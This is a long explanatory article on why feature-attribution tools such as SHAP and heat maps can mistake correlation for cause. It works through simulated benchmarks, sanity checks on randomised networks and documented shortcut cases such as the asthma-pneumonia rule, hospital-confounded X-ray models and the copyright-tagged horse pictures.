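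A formula then sets each customer's chance of renewing. For a customer with an even chance, one extra unit of need (about one standard deviation) raises the chance to roughly 78 per cent, before counting need's effect through usage. Increasing the discount from nothing to the maximum of 50 per cent raises it only to about 54 per cent. Each bug the customer encounters lowers the chance by less than half a percentage point. Reporting a bug has no effect, and neither does advertising.

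Dillon and colleagues withhold two columns, the customer's need and the number of bugs encountered. They train XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees, on the other eight. To find the true effects, they rerun the program that generated the data with one column fixed at a chosen value for every customer and record the average renewal rate. This implements Pearl's do-operator, which no company can apply to its past customers.

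| Input | What SHAP shows | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bugs | Raises it | None |
| Advertising | Raises it | None |
| Discount | Lowers it | Raises it slightly |
| Sales calls | Raises it, but by too little | Raises it |
| State of the economy | Raises it | Raises it by about as much |

The three inputs whose effects SHAP gets qualitatively wrong also have the highest overall scores. Reported bugs and discounts indicate how much a customer needs the product, and the model uses them because the data have no column for need. The data do include what drives advertising, which is usage and the date of the last upgrade, but XGBoost favours simple models, so it uses the advertising column as a summary of both.

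Someone would probably catch the mistake about bugs, because nobody would tell the engineers to add them. The advertising result looks sensible, so the company might discover the error only after spending the money, as Dillon and colleagues point out.

The economy variable's score is correct because the program draws the variable's value independently of everything else, so no confounder can distort the score and no other column carries the same information. An analyst can check whether an input is independent of the other columns, but has to know how the values were produced to tell whether it is also independent of things nobody recorded.

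### What double machine learning can repair

Double machine learning is a statistical method for estimating the effect of one variable while controlling for others. To estimate how advertising affects renewal, it trains one model to predict advertising and another to predict renewal, both from the other columns. It then checks whether customers who received more advertising than predicted also renewed more often than predicted.

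Dillon and colleagues find no evidence that advertising has an effect, which is the right answer. The P-value is 0.85, meaning that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85 per cent of the time. This does not prove that the effect is zero. In this simulation, usage and the upgrade date determine advertising to within about 5 per cent, so the method has little independent variation in advertising from which to estimate its effect.

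The same method fails on discounts. It estimates a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. Because need is missing from the data, the first model cannot fully predict the discounts that sales staff offer to lukewarm customers. Those customers therefore still tend to get larger discounts than it predicts, and they still renew less often. The output does not reveal the problem, so an analyst would have to ask the sales staff how they set discounts.

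The analyst also has to choose the right columns to control for. Sales calls increase renewals partly by leading to other interactions with the customer, so controlling for interactions hides part of the calls' effect. Dillon and colleagues recommend leaving interactions out, but suggest that controlling for a column is generally safer when the analyst is unsure. That is reasonable for columns recorded before the outcome, but would be bad advice for an exit survey, because controlling for something the outcome influences can create spurious effects.

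If nobody can measure the confounder, the company needs a source of randomness. It could assign discounts by lottery. It could also e-mail a random group of customers to encourage them to try a feature, then use the e-mail to estimate the effect of the feature itself. Sometimes it can use an existing administrative rule, such as one that gives a benefit only to customers above a revenue threshold, because customers just above and just below the threshold are otherwise similar. A company with 10,000 subscribers has far more chances to do this than a board considering one country.

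### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Dillon and colleagues designed their example to go wrong, so it is weak evidence about less contrived data. Cickovic and Serafino ran a larger test in *Explainability in machine learning*. Both work at the Bank of England, but they published the test on a staff blog, where posts do not necessarily reflect the Bank's views.

They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model (linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) and applied SHAP, LIME and two other attribution methods to each. Then they compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the ranking by true weight. They repeated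 the entire procedure 500 times.

Their measure of agreement, Spearman's ρ, is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if the most important of ten inputs drops to last place and the other nine each move up one, ρ is 0.45.

With independent inputs, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated inputs, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the agreement was negative. In many runs, a method ranked one of the three strongest true causes far down the list or outside the top ten. The spread is as worrying as the medians, because an analyst has only one dataset and can't tell whether it has produced one of the bad results.

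What went wrong in those runs is less clear. Cickovic and Serafino compare the scores with the weights that generated the data, not with what each fitted model uses. If a random forest relies on an unimportant input because it is correlated with an important one, an attribution method that accurately reports this is counted as wrong. The test therefore measures the combined error of model and method. This is the error that matters to someone who wants to know about the world, but it doesn't show that the methods misdescribe the models.

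*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports much better results. It uses simulated data on share returns, loan defaults and fraud. Each dataset typically has two inputs that cause the outcome and two or three that do not. Some of the non-causal inputs share a common cause with the outcome, and those in the fraud data are consequences of the fraud, such as an account lock. About 98 per cent of the inputs that SHAP ranked in the top two for XGBoost models were true causes. For XGBoost's built-in importance score, the figure was 100 per cent.

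These figures are evidence that attribution scores can sometimes point to causes. But choosing two inputs out of four or five is easier than ranking the most important of fifty, and the simulated data were unusually complete. XGBoost explained 95 per cent of the variation in share returns, far more than any real forecaster does. When the recorded inputs explain nearly all the variation, a hidden confounder can do little to distort the scores.

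Even under these conditions, SHAP gave roughly a quarter of its total attribution to the consequences of fraud. A bank that read the chart as a list of causes might lock fewer accounts to try to prevent fraud, even though the locks are a result of fraud.

The preprint also has technical weaknesses. Its experiments used a single random seed, so readers cannot tell how much the results vary. It reports identical scores for three methods that rely on a model's gradients, although decision trees have no useful gradients. Those scores are 41 per cent when two of five inputs are causes and 50 per cent when two of four are. Random guessing would produce almost exactly the same scores, so they are probably not evidence of how well the three methods work.

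### Training a network to estimate causal effects

Double machine learning requires someone to choose a supposed cause and decide what to control for. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, tried to remove that requirement. Their neural network takes a table of data and estimates the causal effect of every input at once. For an input X and an outcome Y, the quantity it estimates is

τ = (E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / σ,

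where E means the average, X is in standard deviations from its mean, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. If τ is 0.5, then moving the input from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raises the outcome by half a standard deviation.

Real tables don't include the true value of τ, so the team generated artificial tables from eleven families of causal models, some with hidden confounders. In each of 150,000 training steps, the network estimated the effects for a few tables, and the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the true effects.

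The two different worlds in the example of store openings produced identical data, but those data followed normal distributions. Data with other distributions can contain evidence of which variable influences which. Suppose X is the roll of one die and Y is the total after adding a second die. Whatever X is, Y can take six values. But if Y is 2, X must be 1, whereas if Y is 7, X could be anything from 1 to 6. This uneven spread indicates that X influences Y and not the reverse, provided that the influences combine by addition and no hidden factor affects both. An older method called LiNGAM uses this kind of asymmetry.

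When several causal models fit the data, FADO can at best average over them, weighted by how common each was in training. In the store example, τ is 0 in the first world and 1.41 in the second. If the training data contained both worlds equally often and no others that fit, the best possible FADO would estimate 0.71 every time, which is wrong in both worlds.

The team tested FADO on 500 new causal models of each type, with five inputs and 512 rows of data per model. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true effects in four of their eight settings.

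| Method | Linear, not normal | Linear, normal | Curved (polynomial) | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Double machine learning | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

SHAP did no better than plain correlation in any of the eight settings. SHAP doesn't measure causal effects, so this isn't a defect, but an analyst looking for causes would have done at least as well with correlation alone. The comparison is unfair to double machine learning because the team applied it to every column in turn without choosing suitable controls.

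LiNGAM is almost perfect when its assumptions hold but much less accurate when they don't, and with normally distributed data it does worse than plain correlation. FADO's scores have a similar weakness, since the test models came from the same families as the training models. It did much worse on data not generated from those families.

One of these tests used data from a real marketing experiment that randomly assigned customers to receive either an e-mail about men's merchandise or no e-mail, and recorded who visited the website. The team added several false columns, including a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing this copy can't make anyone visit the website, so its true effect is zero, but FADO estimated +1.03. FADO also missed the e-mail's real effect, estimating it at −0.01. In simulations, Flaxman and colleagues had found that FADO correctly estimated zero effect for inputs that were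 consequences of the outcome.

Another test used a light tunnel, a physical device with controls that researchers can set independently and passive sensors that only record. FADO gave one of these sensors a τ of 0.92, higher than for any of the three colours of light. The true values were 0 for the sensor and 1.70 for blue light, and a standard adjustment based on the known causal structure gave 0.03 and 1.58. In a simulation with hidden confounders, FADO scored 0.80, while a method that received the true causal model scored 0.94. In both tests, knowing how the data arose improved the estimates considerably.

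FADO also did well on 124 real randomised trials, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, though a competing network designed for single treatments scored 0.96. But randomisation removes confounding, so comparing the average outcomes of the two groups is enough to find the effect in such a trial, and the team used that comparison to calculate the measured effects.

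Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that FADO does not estimate effect sizes accurately, and recommend it for ranking inputs and identifying those with no effect. Its uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 82 per cent of the time in a favourable setting and 39 per cent in the linear setting with normal data. However, the widest intervals tend to belong to the worst estimates, so their width helps a user decide which estimates to distrust.

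For a retailer with forty past market entries, FADO could at most suggest which inputs to investigate first. Its main tests used tables with more than twelve times as many rows.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A more basic test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Julius Adebayo and five co-authors introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and compared the heat maps from before and after. They randomised the whole network at once, then one layer after another until all were random, then single layers with the rest left intact. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

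In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and retrained the network. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. A method that mostly traces the outlines of objects would behave this way, because the outlines are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

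*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one of them determines the label. Failing on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable everywhere. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since its map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

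The same problem affects methods that look inside language models. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many spots in its brain that some appeared, by chance, to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, using random weights. Parts of the model's internal activity still correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity, also predicted this with some success.

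Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the chance correlations, but a probe may still succeed on a random network, because the network scrambles its input without destroying it and the probe can recover information about the words. Finding sentiment in a trained network therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to detect it, let alone that its answers depend on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. In the paper's own tests of probes, some findings disappeared after this comparison and others became much weaker.

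*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activity into patterns that people hope correspond to concepts. Researchers often use automatic scores to judge how easy these patterns are to interpret. In many settings, patterns from random networks scored about as well as patterns from trained ones.

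A board could ask its analyst for a similar randomised test, which takes little work. The analyst would shuffle the profits among the forty past market entries, retrain the model and produce a new SHAP chart. If the new chart looks as convincing as the original, the board should not treat a convincing chart as evidence of a real pattern.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Explanations have helped developers catch models that rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data but fail when conditions change. A shortcut is easy to recognise in a heat map after someone has pointed it out. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for.

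The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared in only one class, such as X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10 per cent.

When an image contained the tag or the stripes, heat maps from the defective model highlighted them. All the methods performed poorly on the blur. The maps also often highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. The team scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that did not.

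The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A random half of the participants received a warning that the model might rely on false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
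|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale, but did not lead people to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on an idea the user specifies in advance, so they can reveal a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for one. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because people who received a warning but no explanation rated the defective model above the sound one.

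*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues' results are compatible with this. For three of the four heat-map methods, the sound and defective models produced only weakly similar maps of hand X-rays without the tag, so there was a difference to detect. But an engineer who doesn't suspect a defect usually has no sound version of the model for comparison.

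Unsuspected cues may be easier to find in tables, where every column has a name. In the marketing test by Flaxman and colleagues, SHAP gave the planted copy of the outcome a score of 3.67, compared with 0.07 for another false column that was correlated with the e-mail. An analyst who saw an unfamiliar column score so far above the rest would have good reason to ask where it came from, but might not do so if it had a plausible name, such as "customer engagement".

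### How often such errors occur in practice

In the finance data, SHAP ranked the true causes first in almost every case. In the subscription example, two of the three inputs it scored highest overall had no effect, and it reversed the direction of the third's effect. The model in the finance preprint had columns for the main causes, while Dillon and colleagues withheld the most important one from theirs. No simulation can show how often people are misled this way in practice, because the error rate depends on what the designers put in.

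Generating hundreds of worlds at random does not solve this problem. In most of FADO's families, the program linked each pair of variables with 35 per cent probability. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for furniture markets, or how many of the important variables a typical company fails to record.

To estimate the real error rate, researchers would need a representative sample of decisions in which people relied on an explanation, and separate evidence of what each input actually did. Companies could collect that evidence by experiment for discounts and e-mails, but mostly not for market entries, since each company usually enters a given country only once.

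## Documented cases of correlation mistaken for cause

Without such a sample, the best evidence from real data comes from a few cases in which researchers traced a model's success to a pattern that nobody wanted it to use. People discovered these patterns in different ways, and explanations helped in only some of the cases.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a project led from the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die, including logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability), a neural network and a program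 that learns if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died. All eight methods did about equally well. Among the 30 per cent of patients that each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

The rule-learning program produced a rule from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, describes this rule. Neither Cooper and colleagues nor Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, print it. According to the 2015 paper, doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where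 treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

The pattern was therefore real and useful for predicting deaths in those hospitals, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. A model trained on hospital records would estimate their risk at 5 per cent and rank them among the first to send home. For every 100 asthma patients sent home on that advice, 20 more would die. In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(death | asthma) under the care patients actually received, but the doctors need P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

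Testing the model on new cases would not have revealed the danger, because the 4,352 patients in the test set had also been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues knew of this weakness and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Patients with asthma violate that assumption. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have produced the right data, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill people would have ended up at home. They suggested randomly giving some doctors access to a model instead, then comparing patients' outcomes.

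The project also had to choose which model to take forward. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team still rejected the network. They assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too, which they knew several ways to correct, but they worried that they could not find out what else it had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct that by changing one weight.

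Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate graph for each input and a few more for pairs of inputs. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846). In the graphs, asthma again seemed to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

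Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk abstract, gives the likely reason: the neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, but the rule-learning program had not, so there was no rule for anyone to read. An interpretable model reveals only the patterns it uses itself, and a more accurate model trained on the same data may use others.

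The graphs also helped reveal problems with the records. About 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database used zero for any rate that was normal or missing. A jump in predicted risk at age 67 was harder to explain. It may have occurred because people retired and changed their health insurance, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out overfitting or the influence of other variables, recorded or not.

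#### What made the error visible

The explanation exposed the pattern, but recognising that it was misleading took medical knowledge. The newer model also gave patients with cancer a higher risk, which aroused no suspicion because it matched what doctors already believed. Plausibility is a weak test of causation, as it was for advertising in the subscription example. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, trained a model to diagnose kidney disease in simulated hospital patients and drew a SHAP chart. Insulin prescriptions had the strongest association with the disease, but only because the model had no variable for diabetes, which caused both. A doctor could easily believe the insulin result, and a patient who stopped taking insulin because of it could be seriously harmed.

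Age, by contrast, appeared to lower the risk of kidney disease in that chart, although it raised the risk in the simulation. This happened because the data contained only hospital patients. Old people go into hospital for many reasons, so the younger patients were more likely to have kidney disease. The reversed sign was accurate for these patients and did not mean that the model was working badly.

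The pneumonia records also contained only hospital patients, so the same kind of selection may have contributed to the asthma pattern. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but sent other mild cases home, the asthma patients in the data would have been less ill before treatment. Caruana (2017) also raises the possibility in his slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The danger of sending asthma patients home depends on how much of the pattern came from intensive care and how much from milder illness. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for this, and none of the 46 inputs recorded whether a patient had been in intensive care.

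A doctor can reject the asthma rule without those figures, but replacing it with a correct number would require them. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma graph or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change makes the model safer, but deleting the graph wrongly treats asthma as harmless, and redrawing it takes the new value from the expert rather than the data.

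Whether the model needs this repair depends on its use. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited version a good model for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which includes sending people with asthma to intensive care. The asthma graph is correct for that purpose, but it would be dangerous for a doctor to base treatment on it.

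The project's members caught the erroneous rule before any trial with patients, so the case is not evidence that a model caused any deaths.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A model can also learn from traces that an institution leaves in its data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested them all on images kept out of training. The table gives the AUC for each test.

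| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Despite the 0.931, training on more varied data had hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. The same network scored only 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, about the same as the networks trained on a single source.

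The extra accuracy came from telling the hospitals apart. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1 per cent of the NIH images. Mount Sinai mostly used portable scanners on inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled its images also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The hospital confounded the relationship between the images and their pneumonia labels.

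The team trained another network to test whether it could identify an X-ray's source. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. A separate network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those of its inpatient wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

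The team then tested whether a model that could recognise a hospital would use that ability to diagnose pneumonia. They assembled training sets with equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites.

| Pneumonia rate in the training set | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai images | AUC on Indiana images |
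|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital was linked to the disease, the better the network did on images from the same two hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict disease, because the researchers changed the link between the two and saw performance change with it. The apparent decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. For the same reason, we can conclude little from the better Indiana results of the network trained on both hospitals' full data.

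The team used heat maps to explain the network that identified the hospital, but not the ones that diagnosed pneumonia. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty. Since a heat map shows where the evidence is in an image but not what it consists of, one that highlighted the lungs for a pneumonia model could mean either that the model had found an infection there or that it had recognised how a particular scanner renders lungs.

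Testing at another hospital is a better safeguard, but it can also miss errors. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, which is air in the space around a lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the air. A network that relies on tubes might do well in every hospital that uses this treatment and still miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. As in the asthma case, the data reflect the effects of treatment.

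#### The rush to detect COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which also required images of people without the disease. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most of the published papers took these images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A network trained to separate adults with COVID-19 from these children can succeed by learning to recognise small children.

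*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, 2021) examined systems that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The systems appeared accurate on new images from the sources that had supplied the training data, but performed much worse on images from other hospitals. This drop showed that something was wrong, and explanation methods helped the researchers work out what it was by pointing to features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers near the edge of the image.

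### The copyright tag on the horse pictures

In one well-known case, an explanation revealed a fault that accuracy tests had missed for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) examined two image-recognition models that were both highly accurate on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 images that researchers used to compare such models. For a picture of a horse, the heat map for one model, a neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider. The heat map for the other, an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner that named the picture's source.

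About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag, which was distinctive of that category. The images came from an automatic search of the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried such a tag, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The test images came from the same search, so a model that used the tag still got the right answer. Neither the organisers of the competition that used these images nor its participants had noticed this.

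Heat maps sometimes highlight a cue that the model does not rely on, as Adebayo and colleagues found with hospital tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited pictures to check whether their models relied on a tag in the horse pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

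The "Clever Hans" in the paper's title was a horse that became famous around 1900 for apparently being able to count and understand speech. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he was unable to see them. Hiding the questioner's face and cutting out the tag are the same kind of test because both remove the suspected cue without changing the task.

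The neural network also had a fault, though it had looked sound in comparison. It accepted only square images, so the researchers' software filled in the missing edges. In photographs of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, because the edges showed sky, and the network had learned to treat plain blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye without noticing this. They found it with a program that groups large numbers of heat maps, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several quite different ways. Changing how the software filled the edges then strongly affected the network's output.

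People reading heat maps therefore found one of these two faults and missed the other. The one they found was printed text in a corner, a false cue that is very easy to recognise. In both cases, editing the images confirmed what the model was using.

### Health-care costs as a stand-in for illness

The models in the earlier cases relied on the wrong evidence, but a model can also do harm by accurately predicting something other than the outcome that matters. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care programmes. These programmes aimed to help people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care.

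The algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need, which seemed reasonable because sick people usually cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. Anyone who read a low score as a sign of good health was mistaking low spending for low need.

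The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with medical records that showed how ill the patients were. They did not use an explanation of the algorithm, and one would probably have been reassuring, because it would have shown that the predicted costs depended on things such as past costs and diagnoses, which is sensible for predicting costs. Feature attribution takes the predicted outcome as given, so it does not test whether that outcome is the right one to predict. When the researchers changed the outcome from cost to measures of health, the disparity shrank considerably.

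A board can make the same mistake with non-medical data. A retailer that wants lasting profit might train its model on first-year sales because those figures are available for every past market entry. The model would then favour countries where heavy opening discounts had attracted many customers, and a chart of its inputs would not show that first-year sales were the wrong target.

### The wolf in the snow and the army's tanks

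Two other stories often appear alongside these cases, but they are weaker evidence of what happens in practice.

In 2016, in the paper that introduced LIME, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin described a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. They had deliberately trained it to make this mistake, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to test whether an explanation would help people notice. The case therefore belongs with the cues planted deliberately in controlled tests. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions wolves and huskies in the same sentence as horses with copyright marks, so a reader could easily conclude that the classifier had learned to rely on snow by accident.

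In the other story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It works perfectly on the test photographs but fails in use, because the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and those without in another. Versions of the story disagree about which weather went with the tanks and who ran the project, and none is well documented. The story is believable because hospital scanners have caused a very similar failure. But without a dataset, a model or a report, nobody can check what the network learned or even whether it existed.

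### Why a list of cases cannot give a failure rate

The documented models are also old. The pneumonia rules date from the 1990s, the horse pictures from 2007 and the hospital X-ray study from 2018, and developers have since adopted larger models and more varied training data. These cases cannot show whether current medical and image models still learn shortcuts, or how often.

The problem may not have gone away. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma really did die less often, so a better predictor would learn this pattern more reliably. A more capable image model should recognise a scanner at least as easily. More varied data can help if they break the link between the cue and the outcome, but Zech and colleagues' combined dataset was more varied than either hospital's alone, and combining the data created a link that neither had contained.

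The published cases are also not a representative sample. A model that recognises horses by a copyright tag makes a more memorable paper than one that recognises them by their legs, which makes failures look more common than they are. Failures that nobody discovers are never published, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The cases are just as poor a guide to how often explanations expose a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues were presenting a new tool for analysing heat maps, so they chose examples in which it found something. Caruana and colleagues were arguing for interpretable models. Their examples show that explanations can expose serious errors, but not how many errors the same methods missed elsewhere.

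Cases where a model mistakes correlation for cause are unusually easy to find in medicine and image recognition. Researchers can rerun the model within minutes on X-rays from another hospital or on a photograph with a tag cut out. A retailer cannot rerun a failed market entry, and its managers can attribute the failure to the economy or a competitor. The shortage of documented cases from corporate strategy is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare there.

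## Re-analyses that found chance or leakage behind apparent predictions

The asthma rule and the horse classifier relied on real patterns, since pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often and many horse pictures did carry a copyright tag. A model can also rely on a pattern that does not exist outside its own data, which can arise by chance or because information about the outcome leaked into the inputs. Researchers have found such patterns by redoing published analyses, including forecasts of where civil war will break out.

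### A thousand indicators and twenty crises

Suppose a retailer wants to forecast how far its sales will fall in the next economic crisis. Its analyst has figures for 20 past crises and a list of 1,000 indicators, such as interest rates, timber prices and the number of weddings. The analyst calculates how strongly each indicator correlates with the fall in sales. Suppose also that none of the indicators is actually connected to sales.

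With 20 cases, a correlation passes the usual 5 per cent test if it is above 0.44 or below −0.44. If 1,000 indicators unrelated to furniture sales are tested, about 50 will pass by chance. Only one unrelated indicator in a thousand has a correlation beyond 0.68 in either direction, so the strongest of the 1,000 will probably be near 0.68. That indicator would appear to account for 46 per cent of the variation in sales (0.68 squared). If it is the number of weddings, people may explain the correlation by saying that newly-weds buy furniture, even though it arose by chance.

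In a model built on this indicator, SHAP would give weddings a high score, and removing them would make the model fit the 20 crises much worse. Both results would correctly show that the model uses weddings, even though their link to the crises is a coincidence. Adding more indicators would only make the model look better, because a linear model with 19 unrelated inputs can reproduce all 20 outcomes exactly.

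More cases would make the chance correlations weaker, but would not reduce their number. With 200 crises, about 50 indicators would still pass the test, but the strongest correlation would be only about 0.23. Trying more indicators produces more false discoveries, and having fewer cases makes them look stronger. Both problems affect strategic decisions, because analysts can choose from thousands of indicators but have few precedents to test them on.

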